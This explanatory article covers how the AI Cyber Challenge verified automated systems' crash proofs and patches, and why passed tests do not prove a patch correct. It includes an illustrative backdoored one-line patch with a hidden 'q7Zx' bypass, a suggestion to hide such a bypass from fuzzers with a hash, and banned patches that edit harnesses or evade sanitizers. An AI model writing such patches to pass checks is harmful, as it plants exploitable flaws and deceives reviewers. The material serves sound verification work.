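The organisers' server immediately checked that each submission had every required field and that each field held an allowed value. If so, it returned a tracking number. The server then ran the submitted bytes through the harness named in the submission, using commands that DARPA had also given to the competitors. The competing system could check whether this replay was still running, had passed or had failed. After the round, the organisers could review any result again, using more automatic checks or human reviewers. DARPA has since published the code of the server and the scoring pipeline.

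In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the organisers supplied a proposed change to the code and asked only for flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. An input counted as proof only if it crashed the program with the change but not without it. An older mistake counted if the change let an input reach it for the first time, for example by switching on a feature that had always contained an overflow.

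| What the input did | Points for discovery | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced a crash from a flaw new to this system | 2, falling to 1 by the deadline | Counted as accurate |
| Reproduced a crash from a flaw this system had already proved | No extra points | None |
| Exposed a fault in the harness alone | None | None |
| Failed to reproduce a crash | None | Counted as inaccurate |
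| Arrived in the wrong format | None | None |

Accuracy scaled a system's whole score for a challenge, so that guessing would not pay.

The third row of the table covers cases like the following harness, which copies its input before calling the function under test:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    uint8_t copy[64];
    memcpy(copy, data, size);
    read_name(copy, size);
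    return 0;
}
```

Any input longer than 64 bytes overflows the harness's own buffer on line 3, before `read_name` runs. The crash would reproduce every time and AddressSanitizer would report it, but users of the real software don't run the harness. A replay alone can't show whose code is at fault, so someone has to check where the crash happened. DARPA gave no reward or penalty for such an input.

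Repeated proofs of one flaw did not affect accuracy, but they could lower a system's score. The value of a proof fell steadily from 2 points at the start of a challenge's time window to 1 at the deadline, and when a system sent several inputs for one flaw, the organisers scored only the last. A system that proved a flaw immediately would earn 2 points, but only 1.5 if it sent another input for the same flaw halfway through the window.

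The rule was lenient towards Lacrosse, which finished last. Lacrosse sent more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw, because its software filtered out only inputs with identical contents. Zhang and colleagues record these inputs as one counted submission with an accuracy of 100%, worth 1.5 points.

### Dropping the proof of understanding

DARPA had first planned to ask for more than a crash. Its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (December 2023) proposed that each input come with a "proof of understanding" naming the harness, the sanitizer that should stop the program, and the lines of code that caused the flaw. A system would earn points only if the sanitizer it named was the one that fired. The organisers planned to use the lines of code to check a system's understanding, but not to award points.

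In January 2024, Trail of Bits, the security company that later finished second, raised an objection in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*. The draft took its permitted kinds of flaw from MITRE's list of dangerous weaknesses, which has one entry for writing outside a buffer, another for reading outside one, and a general entry that covers both. One flaw can fit all three. If the organisers built a separate sanitizer for each entry and accepted only one answer, a valid proof could be rejected because the system had chosen another entry that also fit. The company asked for sanitizers that covered broader categories.

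For the semifinal that August, DARPA kept the rule that the named sanitizer had to fire. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) lists six existing tools, including AddressSanitizer, on which the organisers based their sanitizers. AddressSanitizer reports both forbidden reads and forbidden writes, so most of the overlap would have disappeared if each tool counted as one sanitizer. The guide does not specify how finely the organisers divided the tools into sanitizers.

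In the semifinal, a system had to name the commit that introduced the flaw, instead of identifying lines of code. A commit is one recorded change in a project's history. The flaw also had to be present in the latest version of the code. DARPA's organisers had reset each project's history to a single large commit, followed by smaller ones of their own making, and planted at most one flaw in each smaller commit. Naming the commit therefore identified the flaw. This was also easier to mark automatically, since several sets of lines can fairly describe one mistake, but each planted flaw had only one source commit. A second proof of the same flaw counted as inaccurate.

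In the final, DARPA no longer required systems to name a commit, and it began counting crashes that no sanitizer had caused. Submissions still included the sanitizer line, but it was now a build instruction rather than a claim about the flaw.

DARPA gave no reason for the new sanitizer rule, but the flaws planted for the final suggest one. Several made a Java program loop forever or use up its memory. An endless loop may not trigger a sanitizer, but the fuzzing engine can still stop the program for taking too long. Asking for the commit probably no longer served a purpose either, because in some challenges the organisers now supplied the suspect change, and in the rest they asked about the whole codebase.

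Zhang and colleagues give reasons for two related changes between the semifinal and the final. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had already proved, which held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at triggering them. The final accepted patches without a proof. The semifinal also used its own packaging for each project, which required a lot of engineering from competitors, so the final adopted the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

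A system in the final could still attach a written explanation to its findings, but earned no points for it. It could earn points by correctly matching its patches to the crashes they repaired, which the organisers could check by running the crashing input against the patched program.

### Sorting crashes into flaws

In 2015 DARPA scored only one proof per program, so it didn't have to match crashes to flaws, but a single challenge could now contain five or more planted flaws. Without commits to go by, the organisers had to work out after the round which crashes shared a cause, and they counted each group as one vulnerability.

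One method compares crash signatures, which record the kind of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. The eighteen-byte input for `read_name` and a longer one with a hundred letter As both cause a stack buffer overflow in `read_name`, called from the same harness, so they fall into one group. This method can miscount, because one mistake leaves two signatures if a program releases memory too early and two different functions then use it, while two mistakes in the same function may leave matching signatures.

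The other method uses the organisers' own patches, one for each flaw they had planted. They apply a single patch and rerun all the inputs. Those that stop crashing belong to the patched flaw, whatever their signatures. With the one-line repair to `read_name` in place, both of the inputs above would run harmlessly, while an input that triggered a different flaw in `register_name` would still crash. This method doesn't work for a flaw that nobody planted, because the organisers have no patch for it. DARPA combined the two methods with others and shared its scripts with the competitors.

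DARPA's guide gives an example of ten inputs, seven from four competing systems and three from the challenge authors, that fall into four groups. Two inputs from one system are in the same group, so they earn points only once. Another group contains a single input from one system and none from the challenge authors, as would happen if the system had found a flaw that wasn't planted. The groups were also used to judge patches, since a patch had to stop every crash in a group.

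The competing systems also sorted crashes to avoid submitting duplicates. According to the slides of Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, its system Buttercup discarded stack traces (the lists of active function calls at a crash) it had already seen, grouped similar ones, and then merged groups that the same patch fixed. O2 Lab, which built Fuzzing Brain, listed signature, crash type and call trace as its criteria.

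These methods failed on shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy of about 19,000 lines. The organisers had planted five overflows in one function, `json_parse_ex`, and the resulting crashes differed only in line number. Zhang and colleagues report that systems that grouped crashes by function or by similarity counted the five flaws as one.

Under the rules, a system that merged the five flaws would submit one input and earn at most 2 of the 10 available discovery points. The opposite mistake, sending several inputs for one flaw, could lose a system at most 1 point, and that much only if the last input arrived just before the deadline. A system in doubt should therefore have treated similar crashes as different flaws, yet all seven finalists filtered out suspected repeats.

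Grouping by patch would not necessarily have helped. The five overflows repeat one pattern, and some systems wrote a single patch that fixed all of them. Grouping by that patch gives one flaw in `json_parse_ex`, while grouping by five separate repairs gives five. A maintainer might reasonably give either answer, so a count of vulnerabilities found depends partly on whose patches are used for the grouping.

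Programs that hang are even harder to sort. A sanitizer reports the line where a forbidden operation happened, but a timeout shows only where the program was when time ran out. One harness for pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, could reach four planted flaws that caused timeouts and two that exhausted memory. The timeouts left nearly identical signatures, so the systems' filters merged them. The easiest timeout to trigger also kept recurring, which stopped the fuzzers from getting deeper into the code. A system could have patched that flaw temporarily and continued fuzzing, but Zhang and colleagues found none that tried.

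### Valid proofs that the systems threw away

Most systems replayed an input themselves before submitting it, because a failed replay on the organisers' server would count against them. A system whose own replay differed from the organisers' could discard a proof that would have passed.

That happened with a flaw in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux machines. The flaw involved a dangling pointer, meaning a stored address of memory that the program has already released, and the program crashed only on the second run of the same input. A made-up function shows how this can happen:

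```c
static char *last;

void log_name(const char *name) {
    if (last && strcmp(last, name) == 0) return;
    last = strdup(name);
    free(last);
}
```

The variable `last` keeps its value between calls. On the first call it is empty, so the function skips the comparison, copies the name, stores the copy's address in `last` and then frees the copy. On the second call, `last` still points to the freed memory, so the comparison reads that memory and AddressSanitizer stops the program. A harness that runs the input once and exits does not trigger this error.

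The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. Systems that ran it only once saw no crash and discarded the proof. The flaw was within the systems' abilities, since at least one repaired it correctly.

Repetition also helps with crashes that depend on chance, such as those that occur only when two threads run in a particular order. If one crash in the 100 runs is enough to pass, an input that crashes the program 1% of the time would pass about 63% of the time, and one that crashes it 5% of the time would pass more than 99% of the time. A single run would reject nearly all such inputs.

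The flaw planted in dav1d was a signed integer overflow, and the difficulty was choosing the right sanitizer. A 32-bit signed integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647, and the C language does not define what happens when a program adds 1 to that value. The addition touches no forbidden memory, so AddressSanitizer does not detect it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, a separate LLVM tool, checks for operations that the language leaves undefined, and it stops the program at the addition. A system that submitted the right bytes but named `address` as the sanitizer would have sent the organisers a proof that did not reproduce. Several teams had included UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer in their systems, but only Buttercup handled this flaw correctly.

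Some systems had trouble running the check at all. Wireshark's 47 compiled harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, or roughly a terabyte in total, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably contributed to the stalls in Buttercup and Theori's system. The pdfbox challenges came with their own copy of Jazzer, the Java fuzzer, which overrode the copy the systems had installed. One challenge based on the image library libavif used a different fuzzing framework from the one the systems expected.

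The accuracy figures cover only what a system submitted, so they don't include these losses. Zhang and colleagues found them by running ordinary fuzzing on the vulnerable harnesses three times after the contest, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each harness. The fuzzing triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including the ones in systemd and dav1d.

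## How did the AI Cyber Challenge judge a patch?

A patch in the AI Cyber Challenge was a unified diff, a text file that lists the lines to remove from a program's source code and the lines to add. A system sent the diff with an identifier for the challenge and nothing else. The one-line repair to `read_name` could have arrived like this, with an invented file name:

```diff
--- a/name.c
+++ b/name.c
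@@ -2,3 +2,4 @@
     char name[16];
     if (size < 1 || msg[0] > size - 1) return -1;
+    if (msg[0] > sizeof name) return -1;
     memcpy(name, msg + 1, msg[0]);
```

The plus sign marks the new line, and the lines around it show where it belongs. A patch could change only source code in the challenge's language, C or Java, so a system could not make a crash disappear by editing the build scripts to leave out the sanitizer.

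### From diff to verdict

In its guide to the final, DARPA described how the organisers would judge each patch:

1. They applied the patch to the source code. If the challenge included a proposed change to the project, they applied that change first.
2. They built the patched project and the harness.
3. They ran all the functionality tests they had for the project.
4. After the challenge's deadline, they replayed the PoVs collected for the flaw, which came from all the competing systems and from the authors of the challenge.
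5. After the round, they reviewed the quality and integrity of the patches.

They tested every patch alone on the original code, so a patch could not depend on another one from the same system.

The functionality tests could include the project's own public tests and others that the organisers wrote. Only some challenges gave the systems a standard way to run tests. DARPA explained in its semifinal guide that it withheld tests because programs that generate patches and keep whichever ones pass tend to overfit, producing patches that satisfy the known tests without repairing the program. The guide also said that the organisers would not measure any new vulnerabilities a patch introduced. The steps for the final did not include this measurement either, although a reviewer could have noticed a new vulnerability.

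During the round, a system could query the organisers' server for the status of its patch's evaluation. It could not learn whether the patch had stopped its rivals' PoVs, because those were replayed against it only after the deadline.

In the last step, the organisers validated the submitted patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on coordinating several patch-writing agents. They could therefore still reject a plausible patch, meaning one that passed every automatic check.

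### Replaying the rivals' inputs

Variant PoVs are different inputs that trigger the same flaw. After each challenge, the organisers sorted all the working PoVs by flaw, and a patch counted as a repair only if it stopped every variant of at least one flaw. In the guide's example of ten inputs, each row contains the variants of one flaw. The letters A to D stand for the competing systems and CA for the challenge authors.

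| Flaw | Input from the authors | Inputs from the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Vuln-1 | CA-1 | A-1, B-1, B-2, D-1 |
| Vuln-2 | CA-2 | A-2 |
| Vuln-3 | CA-3 | D-2 |
| Vuln-4 | none | C-1 |

System A proved Vuln-2 with the input A-2. If its patch prevents the crash on A-2 but the program still crashes on the authors' input CA-2, the patch has not repaired Vuln-2. System B never proved Vuln-2 but may still submit a patch for it, which must also prevent crashes on both A-2 and CA-2. A patch for Vuln-1 must prevent crashes on five inputs.

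The extra inputs can catch an incomplete repair of `read_name`. Suppose a system enlarges the buffer from 16 to 64 bytes. The patched program builds, accepts "Alice" and a 16-letter name, and no longer crashes on the 18-byte input, because 17 letters now fit. A rival's input containing 100 As still overflows the buffer, so the patch fails. If every input in the group had contained a name of 64 letters or fewer, the patch would have passed the replay, even though a sender can still specify a name of 255 letters.

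The check therefore depends on how many different inputs the systems and authors produced. It is weakest for flaws like Vuln-4, which one system found and nobody planted. A patch for such a flaw has to stop only one input, and the system that wrote the patch may also have written that input.

It also depends on the organisers sorting the inputs correctly. If they put inputs for two different flaws in one group, a correct patch for either flaw would fail, because the inputs for the other would still crash the program.

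According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*, this rule was meant to reward patches that address the root cause of a vulnerability over patches that filter out a particular crashing input. Zhang and colleagues report that most competing systems tested a patch against one or a few of their own PoVs while writing it, to save time, and against a larger set before submitting it. In the blog post *Two-year Recap*, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug warned that a patch that stops your own team's PoV may still be wrong if another team's PoV gets through, as in system A's example.

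The rule also gave systems a reason to attack each other's patches. The curl maintainer's post *AIxCC curl details* (2025) describes competitors trying to "poke holes" in other teams' patches to lower those teams' scores. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reports that the company's system tested PoVs against existing patches and submitted ones that might break other teams' patches. Systems could not see their rivals' patches during the round, so they could only guess which inputs would defeat them.

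Such a guess risked little, because a repeated PoV took at most one point off the value of the proof and did not affect accuracy. If the PoV defeated a rival's patch, the rival lost up to six points for that patch and could lose more through its bundle and its accuracy. But the extra input joined the pool for everyone, so it could also defeat the sender's own patch.

### Patches without a proof

Under DARPA's draft rules of December 2023, as Trail of Bits summarised them, a system earned points for a patch that accompanied a PoV. The semifinal enforced this link by requiring each patch to include the identifier of the flaw it repaired, which the server issued to a system only after that system's own PoV had scored. A system that noticed the missing length check in `read_name` but could not construct a crashing input had no identifier to put on its patch.

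The organisers dropped this rule for the final because it had held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at triggering them. Pooling the PoVs made the change practical, because the organisers could replay everyone's inputs against each patch to find out which flaw it repaired. They already had at least one input for every flaw they had planted.

The organisers gave points only for repairing known flaws, meaning those that a system or a challenge author had proved by triggering them. A system could submit a patch without a proof, but if nobody had triggered the flaw, even a correct repair earned nothing and counted against the system's accuracy.

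The three finalists that took this risk each limited it differently. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes before submitting a patch without a PoV, and took into account how well its proven patches had done. Based on interviews with the teams, Trail of Bits thought Theori allowed up to two such patches for each one backed by a PoV. Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until thirty minutes before the deadline. If Theori's system later found a PoV for a flaw it had already patched, it linked the two for extra points, but Fuzzing Brain's system did not.

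Trail of Bits reports that its own system and those of Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted patches without PoVs, and that Team Atlanta had disabled its system's ability to do so before the final to avoid accuracy penalties.

Systems also unintentionally repaired flaws they had not proved. In shadowsocks-libev, one function contained five similar overflows, and three systems patched some that they had no PoV for. Two of the three could write a patch only if they had a PoV. They had proved one overflow and repaired the other copies along with it.

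### The points

For each challenge, the organisers added up a system's points for its four kinds of output and multiplied the sum by an accuracy multiplier, AM:

challenge score = AM × (PoVs + patches + SARIF verdicts + bundles)

The team's score was the sum of its challenge scores. A PoV was worth 2 points, a patch 6, and a correct verdict on a SARIF report 1. The organisers multiplied each of these values by a time factor:

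time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × length of the time window)

The factor fell from 1 at the start of the window to 0.5 at the deadline, so a patch was worth between 3 and 6 points. For a SARIF verdict, the window began when the organisers sent the report.

A bundle was a claim that certain outputs concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch earned half of their combined points, plus 3 more if it included a matching SARIF report from the organisers. A report correctly linked to a PoV alone earned 1 point, and one correctly linked to a patch alone earned 2. If a bundle with both a PoV and a patch had a wrong link, the system lost half of their combined points.

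DARPA said the scoring gave three times as much weight to repairing a flaw as to finding it. Zhang and colleagues explain the values by how much developer time each output saves. A patch directly solves a problem that a PoV only shows to exist. A correct bundle saves further time because developers do not have to work out which patch belongs to which crash, while an incorrect one misleads them.

In the final, patches accounted for about 42% of the seven systems' points, PoVs 29%, bundles 26% and SARIF verdicts 3%, based on the scores that Zhang and colleagues list. Team Atlanta earned 136.2 of its 392.8 points from bundles. Fuzzing Brain's bundles for Java challenges scored a total of −1.1 points.

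A patch earned its points once, however many flaws it repaired. A single patch for all five overflows in shadowsocks-libev would have earned at most 6 points, while five separate patches could have earned 30. If a system sent overlapping patches, the organisers chose which to score, preferring specific patches, then the smallest set that repaired the most flaws, and then the latest version. According to DARPA's description, if a system sent one patch for Vuln-1, another for Vuln-2, and a third that repaired both, the two specific patches would score and the combined patch would count as inaccurate.

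### One flaw, scored twice

Suppose a system proves a flaw and patches it with half the time left, and links the two in a bundle. The time factor is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The PoV earns 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. The bundle adds half their sum, which is 3. All three submissions are accurate, so the multiplier is 1 and the total is 9 points.

If a patch stops the system's own PoV but a rival's PoV for the same flaw still crashes the program, the patch earns nothing and counts as inaccurate. The bundle's score is less clear. DARPA's rule for a correct bundle requires only that the patch stop the PoV it is paired with, and this patch does. Under a literal reading, the bundle is correct and earns half of 1.5, or 0.75 points. But Zhang and colleagues found that seven of the eight incorrect bundles in the final failed because the patch was unsuccessful, which suggests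 that the organisers may have rejected bundles like this one. In that case the system loses 0.75 points.

| Case | PoV | Patch | Bundle | Accurate submissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch stops every PoV | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 9.00 |
| Patch fails a rival's PoV, bundle accepted | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 of 3 | 2.22 |
| Patch fails a rival's PoV, bundle rejected | 1.5 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 of 3 | 0.60 |
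| No patch or bundle sent | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 | 1.50 |

One input from a rival thus removes at least three quarters of the system's points. Rejecting the bundle prevents the system from earning more with its failed patch than it would by sending no patch.

### The accuracy multiplier

The multiplier depends on r, the share of a system's submissions for a challenge that were accurate:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)^4

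The multiplier penalises a few errors very lightly. It is 0.9999 at r = 0.9, 0.94 at r = 0.5 and 0.87 at r = 0.4, then falls quickly to 0.59 at r = 0.2 and 0.34 at r = 0.1. The semifinal used a different curve, based on the number of inaccurate submissions across the whole contest. In the final, errors on one challenge affected only the score for that challenge.

A patch counted as inaccurate if it did not apply to the code, broke the build, fixed none of the known flaws, or was not chosen for scoring. Duplicate patches fell into the last group, but duplicate PoVs did not reduce accuracy. DARPA wanted to discourage duplicates where they would have negative value for users. A second patch for the same flaw gives a maintainer another change to read, while the organisers can use an extra PoV to test patches.

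This difference caused 42-b3yond-6ug a lot of trouble. According to *Two-year Recap*, the organisers announced the final rules on duplicates after the third practice round, and the team had to add two components to its system close to the submission deadline. These components ran each patch against the PoVs for the other flaws. If two patches each stopped the other's PoVs, the system treated them as duplicates and submitted only one. Zhang and colleagues report that the team later lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission process. It earned 70.1 points for PoVs, second only to Team Atlanta, but only 14.2 for patches.

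The multiplier did little to deter a small number of guesses. If the system with 9 points also submits two speculative patches for other suspected flaws at the same moment, and both are wrong, three of its five submissions are accurate, the multiplier is 0.974, and the system loses 0.23 points. If one is right, it gains almost 4.5 points. The guesses raise the score on average as long as each has more than about one chance in 40 of being right, so Theori's two-for-one strategy, as Trail of Bits described it, made sense under these rules.

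Large numbers of wrong submissions led to much larger penalties. Only 31.7% of Theori's patches and 23.3% of Fuzzing Brain's were accurate. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, and think the systems probably generated patches in parallel without filtering out duplicates well enough. Theori lost 16.3 points through the multiplier and Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5, while no other team lost more than 1.1. Without these penalties Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits, but it came third, 8.7 points behind, and received $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

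### Why a broken test cost nothing

A patch that built but failed a functionality test earned no points, but it did not count as inaccurate. In the semifinal, such a patch had lowered a system's accuracy, as did every patch that scored zero. DARPA gave two reasons for the new rule. First, developers routinely submit a change, see which automatic tests it fails, and submit a corrected version, so a failed test is a normal part of the work. Second, a competing system might have no way to run the tests itself, so it could only learn from the server's response that it had broken something.

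If the patch in the earlier example had used `>=` instead of `>`, it would have rejected names of exactly sixteen letters and failed the organisers' test. Suppose the system then submitted a corrected patch with a quarter of the time left. The patch would earn 3.75 points and the bundle would add 2.63, bringing the system's total to 7.88 points instead of 9, entirely because of the delay. If the first patch had broken the build instead, the accuracy penalty would have taken off another 0.03 points. Six such failures would have reduced the total to 6.32, so exempting failed tests from the penalty mattered mostly to systems that needed many attempts.

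Systems could not easily use these free attempts to find a correct patch by trial and error, because they learned whether a patch had broken a feature but not whether it had repaired the flaw. Once a patch passed the tests, it also became eligible for scoring, so further attempts at the same flaw counted against accuracy.

### Banned repairs

Some patches would stop every PoV and pass every test without repairing anything. DARPA called these "Superman defenses" and prohibited several kinds by name. Its standard example was a patch for a double free, a mistake in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice and can corrupt its own records of which memory is in use. The patch would delete all calls to `free`, the function that releases memory. A short test would probably not reveal the problem, but a server that ran for weeks would run out of memory.

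The competition also banned patches that kept the sanitizer from detecting a flaw. A patch could do this by running the flawed code in a separate process. That process would crash while the original one finished normally, so the replay might record no crash. Java patches were not allowed to add or change a Security Manager, a component that blocks chosen operations while a program runs. Such a patch could block the one operation that a PoV attempts, such as opening a forbidden file, without fixing the code that let an outsider request it. For the semifinal, which included the Linux kernel, DARPA also gave the example of disabling the kernel's own sanitizer checks.

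Patches could not edit the harness or the tests either. With this line in the harness for `read_name`, the harness would discard the eighteen-byte input before it reached the function:

```c
    if (size > 0 && data[0] > 16) return 0;
```

The replay would show no crash, but `read_name` would still overflow in the real program. Similarly, a system whose patch rejected sixteen-letter names could change the test to expect a rejection. A patch that changed the harness or the tests in this way earned nothing and lowered the system's accuracy. DARPA listed Superman defences and sanitizer evasion among the grounds for disqualification.

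The bans on editing the harness and the tests are easy to enforce automatically, because a diff lists the files it changes. The ban on unrealistic repairs requires judgement, so it depended on the people who reviewed the patches after the round. DARPA encouraged teams to ask the organisers if they were unsure whether a strategy would be acceptable.

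## What does a passed check establish, and what must still be trusted?

When a system submits a proof of vulnerability (PoV), it claims that some input makes the program fail, and one replay settles that claim. When it submits a patch, it claims that no input triggers the flaw any more and that the program still does its job. If P is the original program and P′ the patched one, the claims are:

PoV: there is an input x on which P fails.

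A correct patch turns program P into a program P′ that does not fail through the flaw on any input and gives the same result as P on every input that P handled properly.

A single run can establish the claim behind a PoV or refute the claim behind a patch. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge tried to refute patches by replaying rival systems' inputs. Successful runs can establish the claim behind a patch only if they cover every input, and `read_name` alone can receive about 2 × 10^43 different messages of exactly eighteen bytes. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general point in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

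A tester could check the one-line repair to `read_name` with 256 messages, one for each possible length, because the overflow depends only on the length of the name and not on its letters. But the tester knows this from reading the code, and the test runs provide no evidence that the letters don't matter.

Checks on PoVs mostly err by rejecting valid proofs, while checks on patches mostly err by accepting faulty patches. A failed replay does not show that a program is sound. For example, systems that replayed the systemd input only once discarded a valid proof.

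Patches are also hard to check because the original program does not show how to handle the inputs that triggered the flaw. A repair to `read_name` could reject a seventeen-letter name or cut it to sixteen letters and carry on. Both repairs stop the overflow and pass the tests with "Alice" and with a sixteen-letter name. But if the program uses names to decide who may open which files, cutting them short lets an outsider register a longer name that begins with someone else's sixteen-letter name and gain that person's access. Choosing between the repairs requires knowing what the program is for, which a replay cannot show.

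### Answers that come with their own proof

Tests cannot settle a claim about every case, but a proof sometimes can, and it may be short. Suppose a program reports that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both numbers. To show that no larger number does, the program can also return the multipliers −3 and 7, which satisfy

1,071 × (−3) + 462 × 7 = 21.

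Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so it cannot be larger than 21. A reader can check this sum without knowing how the program found the answer. Computer scientists use the term "certifying algorithm" for a program that returns each answer with a certificate that a much simpler program can check. A PoV is a certificate that a program has a flaw, but a list of passed tests is not a certificate that a patch is correct.

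Researchers have applied the same division of labour to whole programs. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating system that wants to run code from an untrusted source inside its kernel, where a mistake could damage everything else. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes the method in more detail. The host first publishes a safety policy. This lists the operations that a program may perform and the conditions for each, such as which addresses it may read. It also states what the program must guarantee when it returns control. The process then has four steps:

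1. The producer runs a fixed procedure that turns the program and the policy into one logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
2. The producer finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the program. This can be slow and may need human help, but it happens only once.
3. The host computes the formula again from the code it received and runs a short checking program to confirm that the attached proof proves that formula.
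4. The host runs the code as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

The host has to trust only the checking procedure and its own policy. Necula contrasts this with a cryptographic signature, which can show who supplied a program, but even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. If someone tampered with the code or the proof on the way to the host, the check would usually fail. If it still passed, the code would still be safe, because the proof would be valid for it.

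The method works on `read_name`. Take a policy with one rule, that a copy into a sixteen-byte buffer may write at most sixteen bytes. The original function reaches the copy when `size` is at least 1 and `msg[0]` is at most `size - 1`. The formula to prove is therefore

if size ≥ 1 and msg[0] ≤ size − 1, then msg[0] ≤ 16.

This is false, and the eighteen-byte PoV is a counterexample, with a size of 18 and a first byte of 17. The one-line patch adds a condition:

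if size ≥ 1 and msg[0] ≤ size − 1 and msg[0] ≤ 16, then msg[0] ≤ 16.

The conclusion now repeats one of the conditions, so the formula holds for every message, including all 2 × 10^43 eighteen-byte messages, and no one has to run the program to establish this.

The proof covers only what the policy contains. A patch that deleted the function's body would also satisfy the rule, because the copy would never happen. Necula's main example, an assembly-language routine that adds up the integers in a list, has the same limit. The policy requires the routine to read only valid addresses and, if it finishes, to leave an integer as its result. A routine that always returned zero would pass, as would one that never finished. To prove a patch correct, someone would have to specify in logic everything the program should do, which can take as much work as writing the program.

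### What a million clean runs are worth

Test runs still provide some evidence for a patch, and in one situation it is possible to calculate how much. Suppose a tester draws inputs independently and at random from a fixed source, and each has the same probability p of making the program fail. The chance that n inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. If p were 3 in a million, a million inputs would all pass with probability

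(1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.05.

After a million clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p, the probability that a run fails, is below about 3 in a million. After n clean runs, the limit is about 3/n.

The limit applies to inputs drawn from the tester's source. An attacker does not draw inputs at random, but reads the code and picks one that works. The following line, placed where the real patch would go, shows the difference:

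```c
    if (msg[0] > sizeof name && memcmp(msg + 1, "q7Zx", 4) != 0) return -1;
```

The line rejects any name longer than sixteen characters unless the name begins with `q7Zx`, so anyone who knows that prefix can still overflow the buffer. The patched program returns -1 for the eighteen-byte PoV and for a rival's hundred As, and it accepts both "Alice" and a sixteen-character name. The patch would pass every automatic check described so far unless a tester or a rival happened to send a long name beginning with `q7Zx`.

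A random message matches four given bytes about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a million random messages have less than one chance in 4,000 of exposing this flaw. Lowering the limit on p to one in 4.3 billion would take about 13 billion clean runs, or fifteen days at 10,000 runs a second. If the line compared eight bytes instead of four, the same calculation would give about 175 million years.

Fuzzing does better than random drawing on code like this, because a fuzzer can detect which values a program compares and copy them into its next input. It would probably find `q7Zx` quickly. An author who wanted to hide the exception could have the code compare a cryptographic hash of the letters instead, which a fuzzer could not reverse. The 3/n limit does not apply to fuzzing, because a fuzzer bases each new input on earlier ones, so its inputs are not independent draws.

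A reviewer would surely ask about the four letters in this one-line patch, but might miss them in a patch of several hundred lines.

A Type 1 proof in the Cyber Grand Challenge was very unlikely to succeed by luck because a system had to choose its masks before the referee drew the values. With a patch the order is reversed, since the attacker chooses an input after seeing the patched program.

### Many attempts against one check

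People can use an unreliable source if they have a reliable way to check its output. If a system produces a thousand candidate inputs and one of them crashes the program, the other 999 waste only computing time. Team Atlanta, in its account of the final, argues that combining many different agents works only when their results can be tested. It used sanitizers and the processor's own detection of forbidden memory accesses to detect bugs. It tested patches by replaying the PoV, and described those that passed as only "likely correct".

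The team noted that some changes could stop a PoV without repairing the flaw, such as recompiling a C program to use the memory-protection features of certain Arm processors or wrapping a Java program's entry point in a block that catches every error. Its agents avoided such changes, and the team treated the test scripts supplied with some challenges as a further check.

Repeated attempts against a weak check carry a risk that repeated attempts to find a PoV do not. Suppose a test suite lets through one wrong patch in twenty, a made-up figure, since the rate for real tests has to be measured. If a system writes twenty wrong patches, each with the same independent chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one passes is

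1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Team Atlanta's system stopped as soon as any of its agents produced a patch that passed its checks, according to Zhang and colleagues. This saves time, but if the checks can accept a wrong patch, each further wrong attempt gives a bad patch another chance to pass. Shellphish's system kept all the candidates that passed and ranked them, so it could choose among them, although the ranking relied partly on the same PoVs.

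### What people still have to trust

The host in Necula's scheme trusts a short checking procedure and a policy. A maintainer who accepts a checked result from a cyber reasoning system (CRS) trusts more parts, and the result is only as reliable as the weakest part it depends on.

| Part | What people rely on it to do | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Call the code as the real program would | It reports crashes that no outsider could cause, or never reaches the flaw |
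| Sanitizer | Stop the program at every forbidden operation of the kinds it covers | A flaw remains and the replay looks clean |
| Test suite | Exercise the behaviour that users need | A patch removes a feature and passes |
| Grouping scripts | Match each input to the right flaw | A correct patch fails, or an incomplete one escapes the input that would defeat it |
| Build environment | Compile the submitted code with the requested checks | The replay runs an old version, or one without the sanitizer |
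| Isolation | Keep submitted code away from the results and from other machines | The code under test changes its own verdict or attacks the checker |

Some of these parts are easier to trust than others. Programmers across the industry use AddressSanitizer, so a serious mistake in it would probably have come to light. A harness or test suite usually serves a single project, and far fewer people have had reason to examine it. But a project's maintainers can examine a harness once and then use it to judge thousands of submissions, whereas they would have to study each new CRS separately.

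Faults in the harness, the sanitizer or the build can make a replay look clean when it should not. To catch many of these faults, the checker first runs the PoV against the unpatched program, in the same set-up that it will use for the patch. If the unpatched program does not crash, something in the set-up is wrong, and a clean result after the patch would not show that the patch works. This check cannot reveal that a test suite has too few tests, because no known input exposes the missing ones.

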